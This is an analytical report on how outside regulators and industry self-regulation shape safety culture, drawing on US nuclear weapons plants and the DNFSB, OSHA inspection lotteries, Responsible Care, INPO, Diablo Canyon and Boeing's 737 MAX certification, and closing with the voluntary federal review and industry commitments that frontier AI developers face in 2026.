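The first stage of a modern nuclear weapon has a hollow plutonium core inside a layer of conventional explosive. To cause a nuclear explosion, the detonators must set off the explosive in a precisely timed pattern that squeezes the core evenly. A fire or a bullet is more likely to set off the explosive at a single point. A weapon is "one-point safe" if detonation at any single point has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The US government adopted this standard in 1968. Los Alamos physicists had already run very small nuclear experiments during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 because they doubted that some designs were one-point safe.

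One-point safety does not address the danger at Goldsboro, which was that the bomb's own electrical system might fire all the detonators in the right pattern. A review in the late 1960s therefore also set a limit on the risk of accidental detonation from any cause. The National Security Archive reports that the limit was one in a million per year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. For ten thousand weapons, that is one in ten billion per weapon per year.

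Confirming this from the safety record alone would take about three million years without a detonation, so engineers have to rely on analyzing and testing the designs. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts tried to do this for weapons caught in fires and crashes and found that they could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was.

### How safety devices reached the stockpile

In the early 1970s, Sandia's engineers designed a remedy, a system that puts a barrier around the parts that fire the detonators. A "strong link" in the barrier keeps electricity out unless it receives a signal too complex for an accident to produce. A "weak link" inside the barrier is built to fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong link can fail.

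Getting the system into existing weapons took much longer. Because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, senior officials reasoned that they could "do more studies" and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones. Experts at Sandia found this attitude disturbing. Robert Peurifoy, who led weapon development there, spent years pressing for older weapons to be modified or retired. Sandia named four types that needed urgent attention, and the Defense Department accepted its recommendations in principle in 1979. The same four types were still a concern when Sandia reviewed the history in 1986. One of them, the B53 bomb, had the same nuclear components as the warhead in the Damascus silo.

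Sandia's engineers behaved much as people in a generative organization should. They looked for faults that had not yet killed anyone and kept raising them with people who did not want to hear about them. But they could not make the military withdraw a weapon it wanted to keep, and the clean safety record became an argument against them. The military had reasons besides indifference, since modifying weapons cost money and every added safeguard might stop a weapon from working when the country needed it. Carlson's 1959 study had accepted that keeping weapons ready for war made safety a matter of "playing percentages".

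Congress applied pressure from outside. In 1960, members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited bases in Europe and were alarmed at how lightly the military guarded nuclear weapons there. Their concern helped bring about coded locks, which protect mainly against unauthorized use. President Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe in 1962. In 1990, the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress they were worried about particular weapons, and newspapers reported their concerns. That June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took one of these weapons, the short-range SRAM-A missile, off bombers on alert.

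The House Armed Services Committee also asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the whole stockpile. Their December 1990 report found that only about half of US weapons had Sandia's improved electrical system and only about a quarter had insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off by fire or impact. The panel had no power to order changes, but it had access to secret information and an audience in Congress. The government soon retired many older weapons, although the end of the Cold War had made them easier to give up. The panel also worried about the new Trident II submarine missile, whose warheads sit around a rocket motor and use ordinary explosive. The Navy kept the design because insensitive explosive would have made the warheads heavier and a redesign would have been expensive.

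### Plants that regulated themselves

The Atomic Energy Commission set the safety rules for the weapons plants, hired the companies that ran them and judged whether those companies complied. When Congress broke up the commission in 1974, civilian power plants got a separate regulator, but the weapons plants passed to a new energy agency and in 1977 to the Energy Department, which continued to regulate itself. Sosson (2026) points out in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* that the law still refers to the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these sites.

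Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium cores. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and in 1969, when firefighters narrowly prevented a large release toward the city. In 1988, the Department of Energy closed one of the main plutonium buildings after three people, including one of its own inspectors, were exposed to contamination. In June 1989, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for environmental crimes. The department stopped plutonium work there later that year and never resumed it. Rockwell, the company that had run the plant, pleaded guilty to ten environmental offenses in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

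In the 1980s, the public also learned of problems at other sites, including radioactive releases at Hanford in Washington State and Fernald in Ohio, and reactor incidents at Savannah River in South Carolina that officials had kept quiet for years. Since 2001, a federal program has paid more than $20 billion to sick nuclear weapons workers and their families. Some of those illnesses would have occurred anyway, but the size of the payments makes it hard to call the plants a safety success.

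Secrecy and the arms race had protected the plants from outside pressure, so they are the closest thing in the three fields to a long trial of self-regulation. The result is evidence that fear of nuclear accidents is not enough to make an organization careful. It is weaker evidence against the view that a generative culture produces safety, because few people would claim the plants had one.

### What the safety board can and cannot do

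Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988. The board can investigate accidents and unsafe practices, examine the design of new facilities and set deadlines for reports from the Department of Energy. It also keeps resident inspectors at five sites. Its strongest formal tool is a recommendation, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. It cannot license a plant, stop work or impose a fine.

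The board oversees the assembly and dismantling of weapons, most of which happens at the Pantex plant in Texas. Its remit does not cover weapon design.

The department accepted all of the board's recommendations for decades, but later rejected one on Savannah River's tritium facilities, which handle a radioactive gas used in warheads. The board asked for yearly progress reports instead. Even accepted recommendations can achieve little if the work drags on, as it did at Los Alamos.

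### The pause at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos plutonium facility, known as PF-4, took over plutonium core production from Rocky Flats. If workers put too much plutonium too close together, it starts a chain reaction. The burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby, although there is no bomb-like explosion. Such accidents killed three people at Los Alamos between 1945 and 1958.

In August 2011, technicians at PF-4 lined up eight plutonium rods for a photograph, breaking the rules on spacing. Most of the laboratory's few specialists in preventing chain reactions left during this period. The board's staff documented the shortage, weak procedures, and workers who did not follow the limits. On June 27, 2013, the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused the facility's main operations. Restarting them took more than three years.

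The board had found the right problems and put them on the public record, which made them harder to ignore. But its inspectors could not stop the work in 2011 or make the laboratory hire specialists. McMillan made the eventual decision to stop, and the laboratory's own reviews had also found problems, so nobody can say how much the board contributed. A body with the power to close the facility might have acted earlier, though it would have had to justify halting work the military wanted.

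The board had less success with earthquake risks. In 2009 it recommended urgent work on PF-4, citing calculations that a fire after an earthquake could expose the public to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The department accepted the recommendation and reduced some of the danger, but the larger improvements took years. As recently as October 2025, the board issued a report on PF-4's safety, according to Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025).

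New Mexico's environment department had more leverage over the same laboratory. In February 2014, a drum of waste burst in an underground repository and contaminated workers. Los Alamos had packed the drum with the wrong absorbent. The state proposed fines of about $54 million, and the repository needed the state's approval to reopen.

### The board since 2025

The board is supposed to have five members and needs three for a quorum. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when its former chair Joyce Connery retired (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). Since October 2025 its only member has been Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). After a year without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations, according to The Spokesman-Review. Its staff still inspect sites and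 can require reports. The White House has requested $45 million for the board for 2027, compared with a 2026 budget of $42 million (ExchangeMonitor, *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB*). But in November 2026 the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) said the president had still not nominated enough members.

The DNFSB's access has deteriorated too. In July 2025 it told Congress that the department had denied it nothing in the previous six months. A year later it listed eight explicit denials and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". It could not finish a review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, where a stray current could be disastrous. It also could not see the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at the plant. In late November,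 Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported on the board's trouble getting information about the Nevada site.

Some of the denials stem from a March 10, 2026 memo in which two senior department officials told field offices not to share draft rules and to seek approval before answering any request that might exceed the board's authority. The officials argued that the board is purely advisory and that its staff had gone beyond what the law allows, especially on weapon safety. In a letter that April, the board replied that the same law entitles it to any weapons information it needs for its other work. The board has the better case on draft rules, because Congress amended the law to confirm its access to such documents after the department tried similar restrictions in 2018.

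The Department of Energy is rewriting its own rules at the same time. On August 13, 2026, it revised 46 directives for its laboratories, plants and sites and canceled four more, according to a letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) gives the number as about 58. The senators fear that the changes end standardized reporting of injuries and other incidents. The department's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) says that they remove duplication while keeping strong protections. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed a separate set of rewritten rules, which applies to experimental commercial reactors rather than weapons plants.

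### A poor test of weakened oversight

In some ways these changes resemble a test of a regulator's effect. The plants, contractors and hazards are largely the same as before, and the board did not lose its members because the plants had become safer. But the department is increasing weapons production and loosening its own rules at the same time, so a rise in accidents could have several causes. Serious accidents are also rare, and old habits may delay any effect.

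Measurement is a bigger problem because, if the senators are right about incident reporting, the number of known incidents could fall while the danger grows. The department has already missed the January 2026 deadline to send the board its annual report on preventing accidental chain reactions, the hazard behind the Los Alamos pause. Researchers would need evidence that does not depend on the department's reporting, such as state environmental measurements or workers' medical records.

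They could also compare the nuclear weapons sites with the department's cleanup sites, because the new denials of access that the board listed in April came only from the weapons sites. However, production is also rising fastest at the weapons sites. Even a clear difference would show only the value of an adviser's access, since the board never had the power to refuse.

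## What studies of other industries show about inspection and culture

In the histories of medicines, naval reactors and nuclear weapons, many causes changed together. Ordinary workplaces are easier to study because there are many of them and inspectors visit few. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners are responsible for about 8 million US workplaces but can visit fewer than 1 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Officials have chosen some of these workplaces for inspection at random, so researchers can compare similar sites with and without a visit.

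OSHA inspects workplaces and can fine a factory for an unguarded saw, but a factory does not need OSHA's permission to open.

### Inspections by lottery

California's inspectors used to pick some firms in high-injury industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar, uninspected firms. The researchers followed the firms' injury claims, payrolls and credit ratings between 1996 and 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 percent and their cost by 26 percent relative to the comparison firms. They found no effect on sales, jobs or the firms' survival.

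The study was not quite an experiment, because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery but were not picked. They had to choose comparison firms by industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms that the lottery had picked. For these reasons, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review that shares the study's title, rates the evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The inspected and comparison firms did have similar injury trends before the inspections.

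The same researchers later studied a federal inspection program. OSHA listed workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate and randomly chose which to inspect, and the researchers could identify those not chosen. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarizes the results for 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010. Over about four years, being chosen reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3 percent. Since inspectors reached only 80 percent of the chosen workplaces, the effect of an actual inspection was about 4 percent. The result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Within three years, OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that weren't chosen, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

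The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the effect at 9 percent over five years, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection. The researchers valued that reduction at about $125,000, about 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA. The 3 percent figure comes from the analysis they had committed to in advance, so it is harder to dismiss as a lucky choice of method. The 9 percent figure is closer to what a manager or legislator would want to know, because it describes inspections that took place.

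Other studies of the program disagree. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016), by outside contractors, found no statistically significant effect on injuries or compliance, though it could not rule out a modest one. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and below the injury rate at which inspections became more likely. They estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 injury cases per 100 full-time workers, with the clearest effect in manufacturing.

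*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies from North America and Europe. Inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injury, with a confidence interval from 3 to 43 percent. Most of the studies were not randomized, and their methods and settings differed so much that this average is not very informative. In the two most recent, the reduction was 11 percent. A single inspection therefore seems to prevent about one injury in ten at a dangerous workplace, possibly fewer.

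That is a small effect if regulators are supposed to explain most of an industry's safety. But the lotteries measure the effect of one more visit, not the effect of having a regulator, because the uninspected workplaces had to obey the same laws and their managers knew that an inspector might come. The lotteries also don't measure the effect of the power to refuse approval, which the FDA has and OSHA does not.

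The effect of inspection also depends on the kind of harm. *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial among home-care workers in 96 Norwegian municipalities. Inspectors visited some services, held workshops for others and left the rest alone. Neither approach had a significant effect on workers' health or sick leave. Only 42 percent of the workers answered the first survey, most of those later dropped out, and the pandemic began during the follow-up. Still, the result is plausible. Back pain and distress develop slowly and have many causes, so they are harder for an inspector to fix than a saw without a guard. Hazards in an exploratory field may be more like back pain and distress in this respect.

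### One company, several sites

Inspections can also help separate a regulator's effect from a company's culture, because sites with the same owner share some habits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects* (2017) examines the other sites of companies chosen in OSHA's lottery. One additional inspection reduced serious injuries at those sites by 2.2 percent over four years, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same OSHA region. The researchers detected no effect on neighboring sites owned by other companies.

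Head offices therefore seem to pass on what they learn from an inspection, as we would expect if regulators produce culture. But the stronger effect at nearby sites suggests another motive, since those sites answer to the same OSHA officials and may expect to be inspected next. Schubert and colleagues cite a study in which companies caught breaking rules in one state then committed fewer violations there and more in other states, because they had learned where they were being watched.

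### Chemical makers regulate themselves

If companies respond mainly to being watched, standards that nobody enforces should achieve little. The US chemical industry's Responsible Care program was a large-scale test of this. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's trade association responded with the program in 1989 and required every member to join.

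The six codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. A company that had promised continual reductions in waste could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and a board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the program for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, it had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

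King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Companies in the program were dirtier than average when it began. Afterwards they improved no faster than other companies, and by some measures more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large improvements that had nothing to do with membership.

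The finding that members did worse disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so it is less secure than the finding that members did no better. Their models also explained little of the year-to-year change in emissions, and emissions are only part of safety. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two further studies of the program, using data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted emissions by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants, but reduced its accidents by about two-thirds.

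Both results can be right. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its own workers and makes the news, whereas the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on other people and is hard to trace. Voluntary standards may work where a company already has strong reasons to avoid the harm and mainly needs to know how to prevent it. This gives some support to self-regulation, and also to the view that a third factor, such as liability, accounts for much of the safety.

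The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that by 2002 the association had replaced the program's codes with a new management system and required outside verification of a new security program. King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that such programs can work if someone impartial checks compliance and if activists or a possible law can punish members who cheat.

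Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep their promises to police themselves. The US government reduces penalties for companies that make this commitment and report their own environmental violations. Among industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, those that made the commitment were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to follow through if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor records were the least likely to follow through.

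Outside pressure and internal motivation appear to complement each other here, at least for companies that meant what they said. A voluntary commitment is least likely to change the companies that most need a better culture. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement.

### Reactor owners inspect one another

The best-known success of industry self-regulation followed the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck at Davis-Besse in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake at low power, with no serious consequences. Nobody had made sure that other plants learned from the Davis-Besse incident.

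Within months of the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that owned reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of *Nautilus*, and many of its staff came from the nuclear navy. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how INPO changed the industry. The title refers to the owners' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so that even the best-run company's investment depended on how safely the worst-run company operated its reactors.

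INPO sends a team to each plant every couple of years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who spend about two weeks watching people work and can recognize bad habits that the paperwork would not show. INPO then rates the plant and reports privately to the company's chief executive. In Rees's account, the most powerful moment came at an annual meeting of chief executives, where INPO revealed the ratings behind closed doors. An executive whose plant had done badly had to sit among colleagues who knew that the plant endangered their businesses.

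Insurance also gives reactor owners a financial reason to listen to INPO. US law makes them share the cost of a major accident at any plant, and the industry's own insurer takes INPO's findings into account. In *Why is INPO far more effective*, an opinion piece hostile to the NRC, Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, INPO membership is effectively mandatory, though formally voluntary.

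Peer pressure still had limits. INPO's inspectors had complained for years about Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, but its owner had not acted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the two top executives soon left. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

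The industry did become safer by several measures. The average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. But other things had changed besides INPO. The NRC hired 146 inspectors and trained them more strictly after the accident, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. Owners had also seen one accident turn a new reactor into a billion-dollar cleanup. King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry, unlike the chemical industry, had few companies to organize and regulated prices that limited competition between them.

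INPO is strong evidence that an industry can build a demanding inspectorate, with better access and more practical knowledge than a government might have. It is much weaker evidence that the industry would have done so, or kept the inspectorate honest, without the NRC. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes how INPO reports to a board of executives from the companies it rates, an arrangement that could easily have produced flattering reports. The NRC and INPO now work closely enough that they jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's account of its nuclear safety to other governments.

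### Diablo Canyon and its resident inspectors

La Porte's research group saw this system from inside Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast. Over six months from late 1989, seven researchers had almost unrestricted access to the plant. They interviewed more than 100 people and sat in on shift changes, repair planning and fault investigations. They had not planned to study regulation, but found the plant's response to it too unusual to ignore.

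When NRC inspectors arrived, a radiation protection manager handed them a list of the plant's four or five worst problems and invited them to check whether the solutions were working. He told La Porte and Thomas that his staff tried to be better than the inspectors at finding and fixing problems. About 125 people at the site checked quality and safety, more than a tenth of the production workforce and well beyond what the NRC required. They belonged to several groups that reported to different levels of management, some of them 200 miles away in San Francisco. A group could gain standing by finding an error another group had missed, so a manager who wanted to hide a problem would have had to keep people in several chains of command from reporting it.

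The NRC had given the plant good reasons to behave this way. It had only two resident inspectors at a site where as many as 2,000 people might be working, so it relied on the plant to report its own faults. It penalized faults more severely if its inspectors found them first. In one case the inspectors found a small error in the appendix to an engineering drawing that the plant had filed seven years earlier. The NRC imposed a substantial fine and made the plant check all its drawings against the equipment.

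An inspector could also delay a repair or a restart, and each reactor earned $2.4 million a day. The 125 checkers, at about $100,000 per position, cost $12.5 million a year, which one reactor earned in just over five days. Managers therefore usually complied when an inspector hinted at a concern, provided the change was expensive rather than dangerous. Staff at all levels admitted that they did things they might not have done without the NRC there.

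La Porte and Thomas argue that the threat of punishment had become less prominent and that engineers took pride in searching for errors. They sort companies by how strong the regulator is and how the company views the rules.

| | Company thinks the rules are too strict | Company thinks it can do better than the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator has weak powers | It evades the rules or wins the regulator over | It follows the rules anyway |
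| Regulator has strong powers | It resists | It builds a stricter system of its own |

Diablo Canyon belonged in the bottom right. It is less clear what moves a company there from the bottom left. The researchers also studied a fossil-fuel power station run by the same company, which had far fewer groups checking quality. The company's general culture therefore cannot explain what the researchers saw at Diablo Canyon, though the danger of radiation might explain it just as well as NRC oversight does.

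The plant also had a financial incentive to avoid breakdowns, because an unusual agreement with the state tied its profits to how much power it produced. Managers seldom refused engineers a technical improvement because of its cost. La Porte and Thomas worried about what would happen when budgets tightened and the founding generation retired. They stress that they studied one well-run plant and do not claim that others were like it.

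### Values and practices

Regulators at Diablo Canyon demanded reports, repairs and accurate drawings, and a good culture grew around those demands even though they never asked for one. The NRC had long thought it should regulate plants rather than people, because meddling in management might weaken the owner's sense of responsibility. Norway, by contrast, directly required a good safety culture in oil companies with a 2002 rule.

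In November 2004, nearly three years after the rule took effect, gas blew out of the seabed beneath the Snorre A platform with more than 200 people aboard. A spark could have destroyed the platform. Norway's regulator found failures at many levels of the operator, Statoil, in planning the work, assessing its risks and following procedures. In 2010 Statoil nearly lost control of another well, on its Gullfaks C platform, and the regulator ordered the company to find out why it had not learned the lessons of Snorre A.

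The two incidents illustrate how far a legal duty is from a drilling crew's decisions, but they do not show that the rule failed, since nobody knows how many others it prevented. *How can regulatory authorities improve safety in organizations by influencing safety culture?*, the review that traced six links between regulators and safety culture, does not estimate how often attempts to regulate culture succeed. An older review published by the NRC likewise found that the part regulators play in fostering safety cultures "remains unclear".

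Hopkins argues that regulators should focus on what people in an organization do together, not on their values. *Safety, Culture and Risk* (2005) treats a culture as a set of collective practices, "the way we do things around here". Managers can change practices by deciding what to measure, reward and pay for, and values tend to follow. His example is the railways around Sydney before the 1999 Glenbrook crash, which killed seven people. Staff there cared intensely about punctuality because managers tracked every late train and demanded explanations, which made a campaign to promote punctuality unnecessary.

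An inspector can use this approach. An inspector would find it hard to establish whether a company "values" bad news, but can easily ask how many hazards workers reported last month, how quickly a manager replied, whether anyone fixed the problem and who decides the safety manager's pay. If the answers are poor, the regulator can order a specific change.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) intervened at Millstone, a Connecticut nuclear plant where workers had become afraid to speak up. All three reactors were out of service by 1996, and the NRC would not let them restart until the owner had dealt with how managers treated people who raised concerns. It made the owner hire independent consultants, who surveyed the workforce and reported on progress in public. One reactor returned to service in 1998 and another in 1999. The Union of Concerned Scientists, usually a severe critic of the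 NRC, says the agency has successfully required many plant owners to take such steps.

Hopkins's approach is open to the objection that people can perform a practice without meaning it. A company that must show a certain number of hazard reports will get them, but many may concern minor problems such as loose carpet. Hopkins is aware of this and has described how detailed rules breed a compliance mentality. An empty practice is still easier to detect than an insincere value, and his approach works best when an inspector reads some of the reports and talks to the people who wrote them.

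Some evidence suggests that culture matters, whatever produces it. In 2014, Stephanie Morrow and colleagues analyzed a survey of staff at nearly all US nuclear sites. Sites with better scores for safety culture also tended to do better on several measures of performance in the year of the survey. The link with performance in the following year was weaker, which leaves open whether a good culture prevents trouble or people think better of their workplace when little is going wrong.

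### Paper audits and deferential regulators

Required practices can fail completely even when the paperwork is in order. Federal law requires nuclear plants to have internal auditors for quality assurance. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) tracked ten plants from November 1996 to January 1998 and counted more than 200 reported problems. Workers and NRC inspectors found some of them, and others came to light when equipment broke, but the auditors found none. An auditor whose job is to check that a procedure exists and is properly signed can do that job well and still miss a cracked pipe. Diablo Canyon's checkers worked under the same federal requirement but competed to find real faults.

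Regulators can also go easy on the companies they oversee. The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that agencies gradually lose political support and expertise and come to depend on the industry they were meant to control, which other scholars call capture. By that theory, the NRC should be especially vulnerable because it oversees a single industry and its inspectors work inside the plants. La Porte and Thomas expected to find some capture at Diablo Canyon but did not. They note that Bernstein conceded in 1961 that few detailed studies had tested the idea.

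The NRC's wider record is less reassuring. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, a polemic by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure when it did not have to. It also quotes a commissioner who in 1985 accused his colleagues of being openly hostile to their own mission.

A later decision about Davis-Besse is better evidence because it can be compared with what the NRC knew at the time. In the fall of 2001, NRC staff suspected that the reactor's lid had dangerous cracks and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of December. The owner wanted to wait for a planned refueling, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's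 inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense, but the agency's chairman disputed that conclusion.

This could happen without anyone bribing or threatening the NRC, because shutting the reactor would have had a certain and visible cost, while the danger was uncertain until someone inspected it. How a regulator weighs the two depends on its own culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that a sizable part of the NRC's workforce lacks trust in the agency's management, which the NRC treats as a warning sign when it occurs at the plants.

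### Boeing certifies its own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has as much formal power over airliners as the FDA has over drugs. No airline can fly passengers in a new model until the FAA has certified the design. But the agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA once appointed these employees, who reported directly to it. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed its own under the FAA's general supervision.

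Boeing was then losing orders to Airbus. It updated its 737 with larger engines and promised airlines that pilots would need little new training. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. In the early design, the software moved the tail's stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. Boeing later let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, and at low speed too. A single faulty sensor could trigger the software, which would activate repeatedly.

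The FAA had handed much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing, and some key FAA staff did not know how powerful the plane's flight-control software had become. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and react within seconds, though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

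Delegation left the FAA without the information it needed to use its power to refuse. It also put the employees doing the checking under the managers responsible for the schedule. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that congressional investigators published, 39 percent of these employees said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA hesitated even when it had the information. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the plane might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

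A 2020 law gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act on its behalf and banned managers from interfering with them. In February 2024, an expert panel created by that law found that Boeing's executives and workers had very different impressions of the company's safety culture, and that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against the employees doing the FAA's work.

A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and left out four bolts when they closed it. Nobody had created the required record of its removal, so no inspector knew to check it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its workers adequately. It also blamed the FAA's ineffective oversight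 of known problems with such records. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, had already told Congress that the agency's approach had been "too hands-off" and relied too much on auditing paperwork.

The FAA responded by putting more inspectors in the factories and limiting production to 38 planes a month. Since late September 2025, it has again let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some new planes, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. It raised the production limit to 42 that October. If the FAA published the defects that airlines later found in the planes certified by Boeing and in those certified by the FAA, outsiders could see how much it matters who does the checking.

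## What outside checks frontier AI developers face in December 2026

Frontier AI developers don't need approval from any American or European authority before they train a model, use it internally or release it, whereas the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX. Governments can influence these developers in other ways, some of which have legal force. Whether developers lack oversight comparable to a drug company's therefore depends on who can stop which activities, at what stage, and what happens to a company that goes ahead anyway.

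### A federal review that companies can decline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations, such as breaking into computer systems. The National Security Agency leads the group, and the agency's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

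A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development has reached that level. If it has, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it. The next users are "trusted partners," which the developer and the government choose together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary. Under its own terms, the order cannot be used to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company breaks no rule if it declines the review or releases its model despite an objection. The FDA also gets 30 days to review a company's plan for testing a drug on people, but it can block the trial.

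The review also tests only for hacking skills, so it would not detect that a model with modest hacking skills could help someone make a biological weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on AI developers for money, carry out the assessments.

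Secrecy may also weaken the review by making it harder for AI developers to plan for. Much of the FDA's influence comes from companies planning their research around what the agency will want to see. Ropes & Gray points out that AI developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the NSA's classified criteria.

### Does the voluntary review amount to approval?

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say that a bill requiring government approval before release would "in effect" formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, AI developers in the United States already need informal government approval before release.

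This could happen without any change in the law. Ropes & Gray expects that companies staying out of the review may face informal pressure, especially once their competitors take part. A company that sells to the government, or wants its help, might treat a request to wait as an order.

But Hashim and colleagues make the comparison only in passing, and they name no model that the government has held back. A lack of known refusals would not show whether the government acts as a gatekeeper, since a gatekeeper that companies take seriously may rarely need to refuse anything. We would learn more if a developer delayed or changed a model because of the review, or released one over the government's objection. Outsiders might not hear of either, because the test is classified and the dealings are confidential.

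On the available evidence, the federal review is best classed as advisory, with an unknown amount of informal power. Even if that power is considerable, it is less secure than the FDA's, which comes from Congress, because a president can end an informal practice without anyone's approval. The review also issues no formal refusal that a company could challenge in court and no published decision that the public could examine.

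### An accord with deadlines

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how well the models' behavior matches what their developers intend). They also promised to give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking by models, to accept outside assessments, and to have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding," but the White House announced no means of enforcing them.

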